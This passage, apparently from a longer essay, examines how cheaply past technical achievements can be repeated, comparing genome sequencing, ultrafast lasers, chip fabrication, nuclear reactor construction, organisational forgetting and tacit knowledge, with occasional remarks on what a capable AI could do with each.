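Thirtyfold genomes from these two companies would therefore cost around $700 together in supplies. A complete genome usually also takes deeper coverage, very long fragments that are difficult to prepare, and experts to check the result, but it still costs a tiny fraction of what the first one must have cost in labour and experiment. Illumina also sells an intermediate version that handles difficult regions better. It costs $395, according to Omics! Omics!'s *Illumina Constellation Becomes TruPath Genome* (2026), or about twice the price of the company's ordinary genome.

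Other researchers want more genomes. UK Biobank, which follows the health of half a million British volunteers, finished sequencing all their genomes in 2023 for about £200 million, or £400 each. In the United States, a venture between the Mayo Clinic and the equipment maker Thermo Fisher plans to collect data from a million samples. At Ultima's price of $60 each, the supplies for sequencing them would cost $60 million, as much as NHGRI's sequencing budget for 2020.

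Sequencing therefore shows clearly that reproduction costs have fallen, but it is weak evidence that frontier costs have risen. UK Biobank sequenced about 500,000 genomes for less than the Human Genome Project spent on one, because the price per genome had fallen by a factor of more than 500,000. The total is higher if it includes the rest of the work such a project needs. In 2016 Congress authorised about $1.5 billion over ten years for a programme that aims to collect health data and DNA from at least a million Americans. Most of the difficulty in a project like that is in recruiting people, looking after their samples and following their health for years.

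A capable AI could order sequencing from a company at close to the price leading laboratories pay, and it could do much of the analysis itself. But it would still have to wait for volunteers' medical histories to accumulate. Cheap sequencing would help the AI most where somebody had already collected the samples, or where the DNA came from bacteria or cells that a laboratory can grow in a few days.

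### How a university laboratory got a very powerful laser

The peak power of a laser pulse is its energy divided by its duration, so a short pulse needs little energy to reach high power. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre, delivered in a trillionth of a second is a trillion watts (a terawatt). By the 1970s the obstacle to higher power was that intense light damages the glass or crystal that amplifies it. The usual remedy was to spread the light over a wider beam. To carry a thousand times the power at the same intensity, a beam needs a thousand times the area, so it must be about 32 times as wide. Every lens, mirror and slab of glass must be wider too, which is why the most powerful lasers filled buildings.

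In 1985 Donna Strickland and Gérard Mourou, at the University of Rochester, published a way around this called *chirped pulse amplification*, for which they later shared a Nobel Prize. They sent a short, weak pulse through a long optical fibre, where different colours travel at slightly different speeds, so the pulse came out much longer and redder at one end. They amplified this stretched pulse and then bounced it off a pair of gratings. The gratings sent each colour along a path of a different length, so that all the colours arrived together and the pulse was short again.

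A laser might stretch a pulse a thousandfold, from a trillionth to a billionth of a second. Amplifying the pulse to one joule then exposes the glass to only a billion watts, and compressing it afterwards raises the power to a trillion watts, if no energy is lost. This lower power in the glass lets the beam stay narrow and the amplifier small. Within a few years of the paper, researchers were building terawatt lasers that fitted on a large table.

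The first laser to reach a petawatt, a thousand terawatts, used the same method on a much larger scale. In 1996 the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California adapted one of the ten beams of Nova, a laser it had completed in 1984 for about $176 million. The beam delivered around 660 joules in less than half a trillionth of a second, or about 1.5 petawatts, and could fire only a few times a day.

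Companies now sell petawatt lasers. The French firm Thales built one in the early 2010s for a laboratory at Berkeley. It reaches a petawatt with about 40 joules, because its pulses are roughly ten times shorter than Livermore's, and it fires once a second. Thales later supplied a research centre in Romania with a laser with two ten-petawatt beams, under a contract worth roughly €60 million. Such lasers still cost millions, so the price of owning one has not collapsed as the price of sequencing a genome did. The cost per pulse has fallen much further, since a laser that fires once a second can produce more pulses in a minute than Livermore's could in a week.

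### Cheap watts and expensive pulses

Among lasers, industrial ones, which factories use to cut and weld metal, have had the price fall most like that of sequencing. Many are *fibre lasers*, in which small semiconductor lasers called diodes feed light into a glass fibre that turns it into one fine beam. In the mid-2000s a powerful fibre laser cost about $100 per watt. By the early 2020s Chinese manufacturers were selling them for less than $10 per watt. These are rough market prices, not backed by cost accounts, but a tenfold fall over 15 to 20 years averages about 11% to 14% a year. That is slower than the fall for sequencing in any of its three periods.

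The largest laser facilities have instead become more expensive. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore, which succeeded Nova, opened in 2009 and cost about $3.5 billion, some 20 times as much as Nova before adjusting for inflation. Its 192 beams deliver about two million joules to a target the size of a peppercorn, and in December 2022 they set off a fusion reaction that released more energy than the laser light had put in. X-ray laser facilities, which can reveal how atoms move during a chemical reaction, have also risen in cost. The first to produce high-energy X-rays opened at Stanford in 2009 and cost about $420 million, although it reused part of an existing particle accelerator. The European one near Hamburg, which opened in 2017, cost about €1.2 billion at 2005 prices. An upgrade at Stanford that produced its first X-rays in 2023 cost about $1.1 billion.

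The Berkeley laser has a higher peak power than the National Ignition Facility, which reaches about half a petawatt, but its pulse carries only about a fifty-thousandth of the energy. Chirped pulse amplification made high peak power affordable by letting laboratories reach it with less energy. It did much less to lower the cost of experiments that need a lot of energy at once.

Buying more machines doesn't help with such experiments the way it does with sequencing. A thousand sequencers read a thousand times as much DNA as one, even if they are in different countries and run on different days. A thousand one-kilowatt fibre lasers would cost less than $10 million at recent prices, and together they could deliver two million joules in two seconds. The National Ignition Facility delivers that energy in about twenty billionths of a second, a hundred million times faster. Fusion needs that speed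 because the target flies apart almost immediately, so an AI with a large budget for ordinary lasers could not use them to repeat the 2022 experiment.

Cheap diodes may still lower the cost of big lasers indirectly. The National Ignition Facility gets its energy from flash lamps, which waste most of the electricity they use and heat the laser's glass so much that it needs hours to cool between full-power shots. Diodes waste far less, and designers of future fusion lasers want to use them instead, though they would still have to build such a laser to find out whether it worked. It would need huge numbers of diodes, so whether it was affordable would depend largely on the price per watt, which industrial demand has helped to push down.

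## How far repetition became cheaper: chip fabrication

Laser diodes got cheaper as industry bought more of them. Computer chips, also made from semiconductors, got cheaper on a far larger scale, while the factories that make the newest chips became some of the most expensive buildings in the world.

A chip factory, or *fab*, prints patterns on thin discs of silicon called *wafers*, usually 300 millimetres across, and cuts each finished wafer into chips. A chip contains millions or billions of *transistors*, which are tiny electrical switches. Manufacturers call each generation of their process a *node* and name it after a length in nanometres (nm), which once described the size of part of the transistor but is now mostly a label. A *mature node* is an older generation, usually 28 nm and above.

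### Rock's law

*Rock's law*, named after the investor Arthur Rock, is the claim that the cost of a new fab doubles about every four years, or rises by 19% a year. In 2015 Samsung was planning a $14 billion plant. At Rock's pace, a similar plant would have cost about $79 billion in 2025. In 2025 the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, put over $45 billion into a new fab for its 2 nm process. Compared with Samsung's plant, that implies a doubling time of about six years. In 2024 TSMC expected three fabs in Arizona to cost more than $65 billion together, or about $22 billion each. These totals are hard to compare because fabs differ in size and in what they make.

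*Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) allows for plant size by estimating the investment needed to process 50,000 wafers a month. This rose from roughly $16 billion for TSMC's 5 nm process, which entered production in 2020, to between $28 billion and $30 billion for its 2 nm process, which entered production in late 2025. Under Rock's law, it would have reached about $41 billion. On these estimates, the cost now doubles every six to seven years.

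Much of the increase comes from lithography machines, which print the patterns. The newest ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and can cost more than $300 million each. Delivering one to an Intel fab in Ireland took four cargo jets and more than 35 trucks, and Intel spent 18 months preparing the building, according to EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers. Chipmakers can also reuse less of their old equipment. Bajarin reports that they could keep 60% to 70% of it at the last major change of process, but much less at the newest nodes, because the transistors have a different structure.

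### From the fab to the transistor

A more expensive fab doesn't always make more expensive chips. A $16 billion fab that processes 50,000 wafers a month for five years makes three million wafers, so the investment comes to about $5,300 per wafer. For a $29 billion fab with the same output, it comes to about $9,700. The price of a wafer also has to cover materials, labour, electricity, research and profit.

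The cost of a transistor is the cost of the wafer divided by the number of working transistors on it. If a new process makes wafers 60% more expensive but puts twice as many working transistors on each, a transistor costs 20% less. If it makes wafers twice as expensive and puts only one and a half times as many on each, a transistor costs a third more.

The rumoured prices in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers*. Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, produced the modelled prices, which appear in CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000*. Their "chip" is a large processor that would cover about 600 square millimetres at 5 nm. The last column comes from *Defying Moore*, a journal article on making AI chips with older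 processes.

| Node | Rumoured wafer price, with year | Modelled wafer price, 2020 | Modelled price per chip, 2020 | Cost of a transistor (12 nm = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | $3,000 (2014) | | | |
| 16/12 nm | | $3,984 | $331 | 1.16 / 1.00 |
| 10 nm | $6,000 (2016) | $5,992 | $274 | |
| 7 nm | $10,000 (2018) | $9,346 | $233 | 0.62 |
| 5 nm | $16,000 (2020) | $16,988 | $238 | 0.52 |
| 3 nm | $18,000 to $20,000 (2022) | | | 0.50 |
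| 2 nm | $30,000 (2025) | | | |
| 1.6 nm | $45,000 (2026) | | | |

TSMC doesn't comment on its prices, and the first two columns may agree only because one copied the other. In *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, Scotten Jones (2020) complained that every article he had seen on wafer prices quoted CSET. Jones, who sells cost models to the chip industry, thinks CSET's prices are too low for old nodes and too high for new ones. CSET's model uses the same split of the price between equipment, other costs and profit at every node, but the real split varies. EmbeddedRelated's rough calculation from a press report of TSMC's shipments gives an average of about $8,300 for a 5 nm wafer in early 2022, about half of CSET's figure.

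### Did transistors stop getting cheaper at 28 nm?

In 1965, Gordon Moore predicted that the cost of each component would fall as chips held more of them, and for decades it did. TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* puts the early decline at 20% to 30% a year.

Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops three-dimensional chips, argued in 2014 that the cost of a transistor had stopped falling at 28 nm. Milind Shah of Google supported him at an industry conference in 2023, saying that each new generation used to cut the cost by 30% but that it had been flat since 28 nm. Or-Bach has an interest in the claim, since his company offers an alternative to shrinking transistors, but Google buys a lot of chips and has no obvious reason to exaggerate.

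The table, however, shows that costs still fell up to 5 nm. In *Defying Moore*, the cost of a transistor falls by more than half between 16 nm, which entered production in 2015, and 5 nm, which followed in 2020. That is about 15% a year, slower than in the early decades. CSET's price per chip falls by 30% between 16/12 nm and 7 nm, then levels off. If Jones is right that CSET overestimates the price of new wafers, the real decline was larger.

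The estimates can differ this much because they measure different things. Some use the price a customer pays and others the cost of manufacturing, and a real chip never fits as many transistors into a given area as the process allows. In *Defying Moore*, for example, multiplying the 3 nm wafer price by the area a circuit takes up gives 0.37, well below the 0.50 in the paper's own table.

There is more agreement about the newest nodes. In *Defying Moore*, the cost per transistor hardly changes between 5 nm and 3 nm. Bajarin estimates that it doubles between 5 nm and 1.6 nm, from about $5.40 to about $11 per billion transistors on a large AI chip. His model isn't public, and he is more confident about the direction than the amount. One reason the cost is no longer falling is that some parts of a chip have almost stopped shrinking. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, an online essay, notes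 that the memory cells on one of TSMC's 3 nm processes are the same size as at 5 nm.

The fast decline in the cost of a transistor therefore probably ended around 28 nm, a slower one continued to about 5 nm, and the cost has since levelled off or risen. Newer transistors are still faster and use less electricity, so the cost of a calculation can fall even when the cost of a transistor doesn't.

### Old fabs, shared wafers and home-made chips

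Repeating an older generation gets cheaper mainly because somebody has already paid for the equipment. TSMC spreads the cost of its machines over five years and of its buildings over ten. Suppose a fab costs $10 billion, including $8 billion of equipment, and processes 600,000 wafers a year. The investment adds $3,000 to the cost of each wafer for the first five years and about $330 for the next five. If everything else costs $2,000 per wafer, the total falls from $5,000 to about $2,330. Jones confirms that the cost of making a wafer drops by more than half at this point, but says fabs typically don't pass all of the saving on to their customers.

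Customers therefore see a smaller decline. According to EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes*, average revenue per wafer fell between 2014 and 2019 by 2% at GlobalFoundries, 14% at UMC and 19% at SMIC, three contract manufacturers with no process newer than 12 nm. Even SMIC's decline was only about 4% a year, whereas the cost of sequencing a genome fell by 22% a year in its slowest period. Shortages have pushed wafer prices up again in 2026.

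Old fabs are a good example of established capacity because they tend to stay open. TSMC said in 2019 that it had never closed a fab, and EmbeddedRelated found that TSMC's revenue from 150 nm and 180 nm chips had been roughly level for twenty years. When the memory maker Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009, Texas Instruments bought a fab's worth of fairly new machines at a large discount and put them in an empty building in Texas. But a buyer can't turn an old fab into a leading one just by adding newer machines, because few old buildings could hold an EUV machine.

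TSMC itself began by repeating old work. In 1976, a Taiwanese research institute licensed a 7-micron (7,000 nm) process from the American company RCA, which also trained the institute's engineers. The leading chipmakers were already far ahead by then. TSMC opened in 1987 with $220 million, several generations behind the leaders, and made out-of-date products for companies such as Intel that wanted to free up their own fabs. Reaching the frontier took decades of increasingly large investments.

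Most people who want a chip can have a fab make it from their design. To produce that design they need a *process design kit*, which IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes as the information a fab provides so that customers can design and check chips for its process. Fabs usually require customers to sign a confidentiality agreement before they can see the kit. In 2020 Google and the American manufacturer SkyWater published a kit that anyone could download, for a 130 nm process that was then about twenty years old.

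Customers can also share a wafer. A fab needs a set of *masks*, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer, which cost the same whether it makes one chip or a million. If the masks cost $100,000 and a few wafers $20,000, forty customers who put their designs on the same masks would pay $3,000 each. Universities have shared production runs since 1981 through an American service called MOSIS. Google paid for several runs using SkyWater's process, and Efabless, the company that organised them, sold places on others for about $10,000. Another project, Tiny Tapeout, divides the space further so hobbyists can have a small circuit made for a few hundred dollars or less. Efabless closed in 2025 after failing to raise money, so such access can disappear even when the fab is still running.

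A few hobbyists have made chips at home. Sam Zeloof, a student in New Jersey, made one with six transistors in his parents' garage in 2018 and one with a hundred in 2021. His later process was similar to the one Intel used for its first microprocessor in 1971, with features about 10 microns across. He used second-hand equipment, including a broken electron microscope that he bought for about $1,000 and repaired. It had cost about $250,000 new in the early 1990s. Zeloof's chips were much simpler than Intel's processor, which had 2,300 transistors and was sold commercially. A chip with far more computing power than that processor now costs less than a dollar.

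### Can old chips do new work?

Mature nodes are good enough for many products, such as the chips in cars, washing machines and most weapons. AI is more demanding because it needs an enormous number of calculations. Khan and Mann's 2020 CSET report *AI Chips*, which contains their cost model, concluded that older AI chips would cost at least ten times as much overall as newer ones, mainly because of their electricity use.

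In the table, a 16/12 nm wafer costs less than a quarter as much as a 5 nm wafer. But dividing wafer prices by chip prices shows that it holds only about 12 of CSET's chips, while a 5 nm wafer holds about 71. The 16/12 nm version of the chip takes up about six times the area, so it costs $331 instead of $238. It would cover around 3,600 square millimetres, more than four times what a lithography machine can print as a single chip, so engineers would have to split it into several smaller chips and connect them.

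If the 5 nm chip draws 300 watts continuously and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it uses about $210 of electricity a year, or $630 over three years. The power estimates in *Defying Moore* imply that a 12 nm chip doing the same work at the same speed needs 2.3 times as much power, so its electricity would cost about $1,470 over three years. Chip and electricity together cost about $870 at 5 nm and $1,800 at 12 nm, even though the 12 nm wafer is much cheaper.

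The gap is much larger for mature nodes. TSMC advertised its 16 nm process as using about 70% less power than 28 nm at the same speed. Combined with the other estimates, this means a 28 nm chip would need about ten times the power of a 5 nm chip. Its electricity alone would cost about $6,300 over three years, seven times the full cost of the 5 nm version. This is close to the claim in *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) that chips made with 16 nm or newer technology are at least ten times as cost-effective as similar older ones over three years.

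Today's prices change the comparison. Epoch AI estimates that a modern AI chip uses around 1,000 watts, so three years of electricity would cost about $2,100 at the same electricity price. Leading chips have sold for around $30,000, which includes expensive memory and the designer's profit, both of which CSET's estimate left out. A 12 nm chip with the same performance would use about $4,900 of electricity. The extra $2,800 is less than a tenth of the new chip's price. An organisation that could make 12 nm chips at cost might therefore compute more cheaply than one that had to buy new chips at market prices, although its computing would still cost more than that of a rival that could make the new chips at cost.

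Older chips would still require a larger electricity supply. A data centre with 100,000 modern chips needs 100 megawatts for the chips alone. It would need about 230 megawatts with 12 nm chips and about a gigawatt with 28 nm chips, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. This matters less in a country with a lot of electricity, and IFP, an American think tank, notes that China can generate several times as much as the United States.

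*Defying Moore* is more optimistic about older processes because much of the work in AI is moving data, which a better transistor doesn't speed up. The article splits a program's running time into the share r_bw that waits for memory, the share r_c that does arithmetic and the share r_l that depends on short delays inside the chip. If a new process speeds these up by factors of s_bw, s_c and s_l, the whole program speeds up by

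speedup = 1 / (r_bw/s_bw + r_c/s_c + r_l/s_l)

For language models, the article assumes that arithmetic takes 64% of the time, memory 26% and short delays 10%. Going from 12 nm to 3 nm on a chip of the same size makes arithmetic 14.5 times faster and the short delays about 2.6 times shorter, but does not speed up memory. The overall speedup is therefore 1 / (0.26 + 0.044 + 0.038), or 2.9. Even with infinitely fast arithmetic and no delays, it would be only 3.8.

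The article also describes a 12 nm chip, designed specifically for AI, that would outperform Nvidia's 5 nm H100 according to modelling, but nobody has built it. Nvidia, or any rival with access to newer processes, could specialise its designs in the same way and also benefit from better transistors. The calculation also assumes fast memory, which a buyer limited to older technology may not be able to get.

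### Advanced chips from older machines

The United States put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, and export controls have kept EUV machines out of China. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has continued to advance with the previous generation of lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The finest pattern such a machine can print depends on the wavelength λ of its light and on the *numerical aperture* NA, a measure of how wide an angle of light its lens collects. The smallest possible distance between the centres of neighbouring lines, called the *pitch*, is

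p = λ / (2 · NA)

The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so they can't print lines closer together than about 71 nm in one exposure. Standard EUV machines use 13.5 nm light, which lowers the theoretical limit to about 20 nm.

Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which SMIC makes with N+3, the third version of its 7 nm process. They measured a wiring pitch of 32.5 nm, less than half the smallest pitch a DUV machine can print directly.

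SMIC reaches a spacing of 32.5 nm by turning each printed line into four. It prints lines 130 nm apart, which is easy, coats their sides with a thin film, and then removes the lines. This leaves two strips of film for each line, one from each side, so the strips are 65 nm apart. Repeating the process with these strips as the pattern halves the spacing again. With only one doubling, SMIC would have had to print lines 65 nm apart, which is below the limit.

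KOCPC, a technology blog, points out that each added step costs money and creates another chance to misalign the pattern. If a process needed 30 extra steps and each succeeded on 99% of chips, about a quarter of the chips would fail because of those steps. SMIC is in effect using more time on its existing machines in place of a better one. A wafer may have to go through the lithography machine several times for one layer, so each machine produces fewer finished wafers.

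TSMC made its first 7 nm chips in 2018 without EUV, so SMIC was repeating an existing achievement when it began shipping 7 nm chips in 2022. Notebookcheck reports estimates that SMIC's later N+3 process fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 108 million for TSMC's 6 nm process, which does use EUV. SMIC reached that density with machines bought before 2022 and some Chinese equipment. This is good evidence that skilled engineers can get more out of established tools than earlier users did.

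But N+3 isn't close to the frontier. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, based on another teardown of the Kirin 9030, finds it well behind the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung have sold since 2020. Its density is 38% lower than that of Intel's newest process, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports that the chip also uses energy much less efficiently than its foreign rivals. That inefficiency is a bigger drawback for AI than for phones.

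No reliable figure for SMIC's *yield*, the share of chips that work, was public by late 2026. A TechInsights analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* expected "significant yield challenges" because of the repeated patterning. A common model of yield is

Y = e^(−DA)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. If half of all phone chips of one square centimetre worked, only about 1.6% of AI chips six times as large would be free of defects. Manufacturers reduce the loss by switching off faulty sections and selling the rest as a slower chip. Even so, a process can be good enough for phones and still produce very few large AI chips.

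SMIC clearly makes N+3 and its predecessors in quantity. Huawei claims to have shipped over 100 million devices with Kirin chips since August 2023, according to *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A wafer holds about 600 chips of one square centimetre, so 100 million working chips would take about 170,000 wafers if every chip worked and 330,000 if half did. Over 38 months, that is 4,400 to 8,800 wafers a month, much less than the 50,000 in Bajarin's example. SMIC also makes AI processors. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) consider its limited output a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill.

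The cost of an N+3 wafer is just as uncertain. SMIC's gross margin rose to 29.9% in the third quarter of 2026 (The Standard, *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*), but this covers all its products, most of which use mature nodes. Its co-chief executive, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026), said the previous quarter's growth came mostly from supporting chips, such as those that manage power in data centres. The profits are therefore weak evidence of whether the 7 nm processes pay for themselves. SMIC is also the only Chinese company that mass-produces such chips, so its customers might accept a price that would be uncompetitive elsewhere.

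Memory chips are a second case. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that the Chinese company CXMT, which also lacks EUV machines, uses quadruple patterning for its newest chips and earned 9.5% of the world's revenue from DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in the second quarter of 2026. CXMT was very profitable that year, partly because memory prices were high. But no Chinese company could yet make large volumes of the stacked memory that AI processors need.

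TechCentral's *Huawei claims chip design breakthrough* describes Huawei's plan to match the density of a 1.4 nm process within five years. TSMC expects to reach 1.4 nm in 2028. Huawei's new approach, LogicFolding, shortens the wiring inside a chip instead of relying on smaller transistors. The first processor to use it, the Kirin 9050, went on sale in autumn 2026, and Huawei claims a 53.5% increase in density. If the comparison is with N+3, that would be about 173 million transistors per square millimetre, close to the figure usually given for TSMC's 5 nm process. Huawei hasn't published independent measurements. If "folding" means stacking circuits on top of each other, the higher density also takes more silicon per chip, so the transistors may not be any cheaper.

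## Where repeating a past achievement stays expensive

Genomes and transistors got cheaper because laboratories and factories repeated nearly the same steps billions of times. Companies that build power stations or airliners repeat their work far less often, and sometimes each new unit costs more than the last. Nuclear power is the best-documented example.

### Reactors that got more expensive

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, estimated a learning rate of −115% from 107 American nuclear plants. This means the cost per unit of capacity more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled.

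An average over different kinds of reactor could hide falling costs within each kind, so the paper also looked separately at the four standard designs that American utilities built most. Costs rose in all four. The first plant was the cheapest in three of them and among the cheapest in the fourth. Official guidelines had assumed that costs would fall. Under one of them, costs fall 6% with each doubling in the number of reactors built, once the industry has built about eight large ones. Even at that rate from the first plant onwards, building 107 plants, which is fewer than seven doublings, would have cut the cost by only about a third.

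To find the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues split the cost of one standard plant into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as head-office engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72% of the increase, although the reactor model had stayed the same. According to a 1988 government database, the cause was safety rules that changed during construction, which forced engineers to redesign plants and crews to redo finished work. Workers also installed 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour at the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, in 1987 than in 1976. Interviews from the period suggest that skilled workers were unproductive for three-quarters of their scheduled hours, mostly because tools or materials were missing or other crews were in the way.

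After 1987 the design itself became more expensive. Westinghouse's newer reactor uses natural air flow to cool itself in an emergency, which required separating the steel and concrete layers of the containment building. The steel had to be five times thicker to stand alone, and the extra thickness accounts for about 70% of the increase in the building's cost between 1987 and 2017. Wright's law describes the cost of making the same thing again, so it doesn't quite apply to a safer reactor. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute only about 30% of the building's total cost increase since 1976 directly to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site. The building's direct costs were only 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant, so these percentages may not hold for the rest of it.

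France was a better test of whether repetition makes reactors cheaper, because a single state-owned utility, EDF, ordered nearly all of its reactors in large batches. Grubler (2009), in *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000*, estimated that the cost per kilowatt rose from about 4,200 francs in the mid-1970s to about 14,500 for the last four of the 58 reactors, in constant 1998 francs. Average construction time doubled from 63 months to 126. Grubler blames EDF's move to larger reactors, the replacement of proven American designs with French ones, and above all an entirely new French design at the end. The journal version, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), calls the rise in costs "negative learning by doing".

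But Grubler had to infer these costs from EDF's yearly spending, because nobody had published figures for individual reactors. The French state auditor released the actual construction costs in 2012. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used them in *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* (2015) and found that costs rose about 1.5-fold between the first reactor and the last, compared with sevenfold in the United States. An earlier version, a 2012 working paper, shows that Grubler's estimates were accurate for the first reactors but too high for the later ones. Costs also fell as EDF built more reactors of the same type. This undermines Grubler's suggestion that rising costs are inherent in nuclear power, but it supports his explanation of what went wrong in France, because EDF gave up some of the benefit of repetition each time it changed the design.

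Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, objected that the earlier studies covered only 26% of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010. They collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries and found that the trends varied a lot, according to the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power and employed two of the three. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, accused them of choosing their data selectively and of relying on *overnight costs*, which leave out interest during construction.

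Slower construction also means more interest. Suppose a utility spends money evenly over the construction period and pays 7% a year on it. Interest adds about 21% to the cost of a plant that takes 63 months to build and about 48% to the cost of one that takes 126. If overnight cost also rose 1.5-fold, the total cost with interest would rise 1.8-fold, still only about half of Grubler's estimate.

The strongest evidence in the other direction comes from China. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, found that construction costs there had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. They attribute this mainly to Chinese suppliers, which make some components for half the price of imports, and also mention stable regulation and cheap state finance. Chinese builders typically take five or six years per reactor, roughly half as long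 as French and American ones. South Korea's costs also fell under a similar strategy.

However, China built most of its 58 reactors after the early 2000s, so most of the repetition came when costs were flat. Buying from local suppliers also saves money only once. Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that independently checked cost figures from China and South Korea are mostly missing. If the Chinese figures are right, a country can keep reactor costs from rising by building the same few designs under stable rules, but it shouldn't expect them to fall anything like sequencing costs did.

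### What organisations forget

Wright's law assumes that producers keep what they learn. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) tested this using Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, an airliner with a production run of 250. Orders collapsed in the mid-1970s, and the labour needed for each plane rose again. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost about 4% of its accumulated experience every month, so only about 60% remained after a year. He also found that experience with one version of the plane carried over only partly to the next, as EDF seems to have found with its reactors.

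In a simplified version of his model, experience E changes each month according to

E(next month) = 0.96 · E + q

where q is the number of planes the company finishes that month. If it builds one a month, E levels off at 25, because by then the company forgets as much each month as it learns. At four planes a month, E levels off at 100. At Wright's learning rate of 20%, a plane would then cost 36% less. If production drops back to one a month, E shrinks to about 42 after three years and the cost rises by about a third. A factory that forgets therefore can't make a product steadily cheaper just by continuing to make it. It has to keep making it faster.

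Other evidence suggests that forgetting is weaker than this. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes a study of strikes at the factories that built the L-1011 and MD-80 airliners. Costs rose slightly around each strike and then quickly returned to normal, probably because managers and supervisors stayed and filled in on the production line. Ford's armoured cars also kept getting cheaper to build after wartime production fell. Labour per plane can also rise for reasons other than forgetting, such as crews waiting for parts. But a strike is short and leaves most of the organisation in place, so these cases are weak evidence of what happens when a production line closes for decades.

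Repeating a past achievement proved expensive for the American nuclear weapons programme. In the 1980s it made a classified material code-named Fogbank, then closed the plant. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, later needed Fogbank again for a refurbishment programme. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government spending for Congress, reported that the first refurbished weapon had been delayed from September 2007 to September 2008 and that NNSA had spent $69 million on the production problems. GAO also found that NNSA had no consistent cost baseline for the refurbishment programme, which made its total cost difficult to determine.

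GAO said that NNSA had lost the knowledge of how to make the material, because it had kept few records and almost everyone with the expertise had retired or left. NNSA denies this in answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It accepts that retirements made the work harder, but says it has solved the problems and that the new material is at least as good as the old. NNSA has an obvious interest in saying so. Either way, NNSA was rich and determined, yet it repeated its own work only after a costly delay. GAO's warning seems to have had limited effect, since GAO later closed one of its recommendations as not implemented and found the same problem in newer warhead programmes.

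### Skills that nobody wrote down

Some know-how never gets into records, so better records wouldn't have solved the whole problem. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None got one working from published papers alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people at a laboratory that already had a working laser.

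Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi extended this idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Weapons designers told them that the work depended on judgement acquired over years, mostly from experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a generation of designers retired without training successors, the weapons would in a sense be uninvented, even if the documents survived. People could still rebuild them, but it would be more like inventing them again than following instructions.

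Britain's bomb project gives some support to this argument. British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, which took about three years, yet Britain needed more than five years to get from its 1947 decision to build a bomb to its first test. The imitators Mansfield studied, by contrast, took about 70% as long as the original innovators. But Britain spent far less than the United States had, so tacit knowledge alone doesn't explain the delay.

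An AI might pass on this kind of know-how by answering a beginner's questions as they came up. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026) reports a randomised trial of this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half could use leading mid-2025 AI models as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) finished the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group.

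Too few people finished for the trial to show much about the difference between the groups. By a rough calculation, the AI group's true success rate could have been anything from far below the other group's to almost double it. A trial would need about 300 people in each group to reliably detect a doubling. Results on individual tasks slightly favoured AI, whose users did better on four of the five. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval around that estimate ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or even lowered the chance of success.

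The clearer result is that more than nine in ten people in both groups failed, despite good written advice. We would expect this if the difficulty lay in handling equipment and noticing small mistakes. A beginner who doesn't recognize a mistake won't ask about it. Models have improved a lot since mid-2025, and one that watched through a camera could point out mistakes nobody had asked about. The trial didn't test that, and it is even weaker evidence about an AI that hired professionals or controlled a robot itself.

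### Which achievements become cheap

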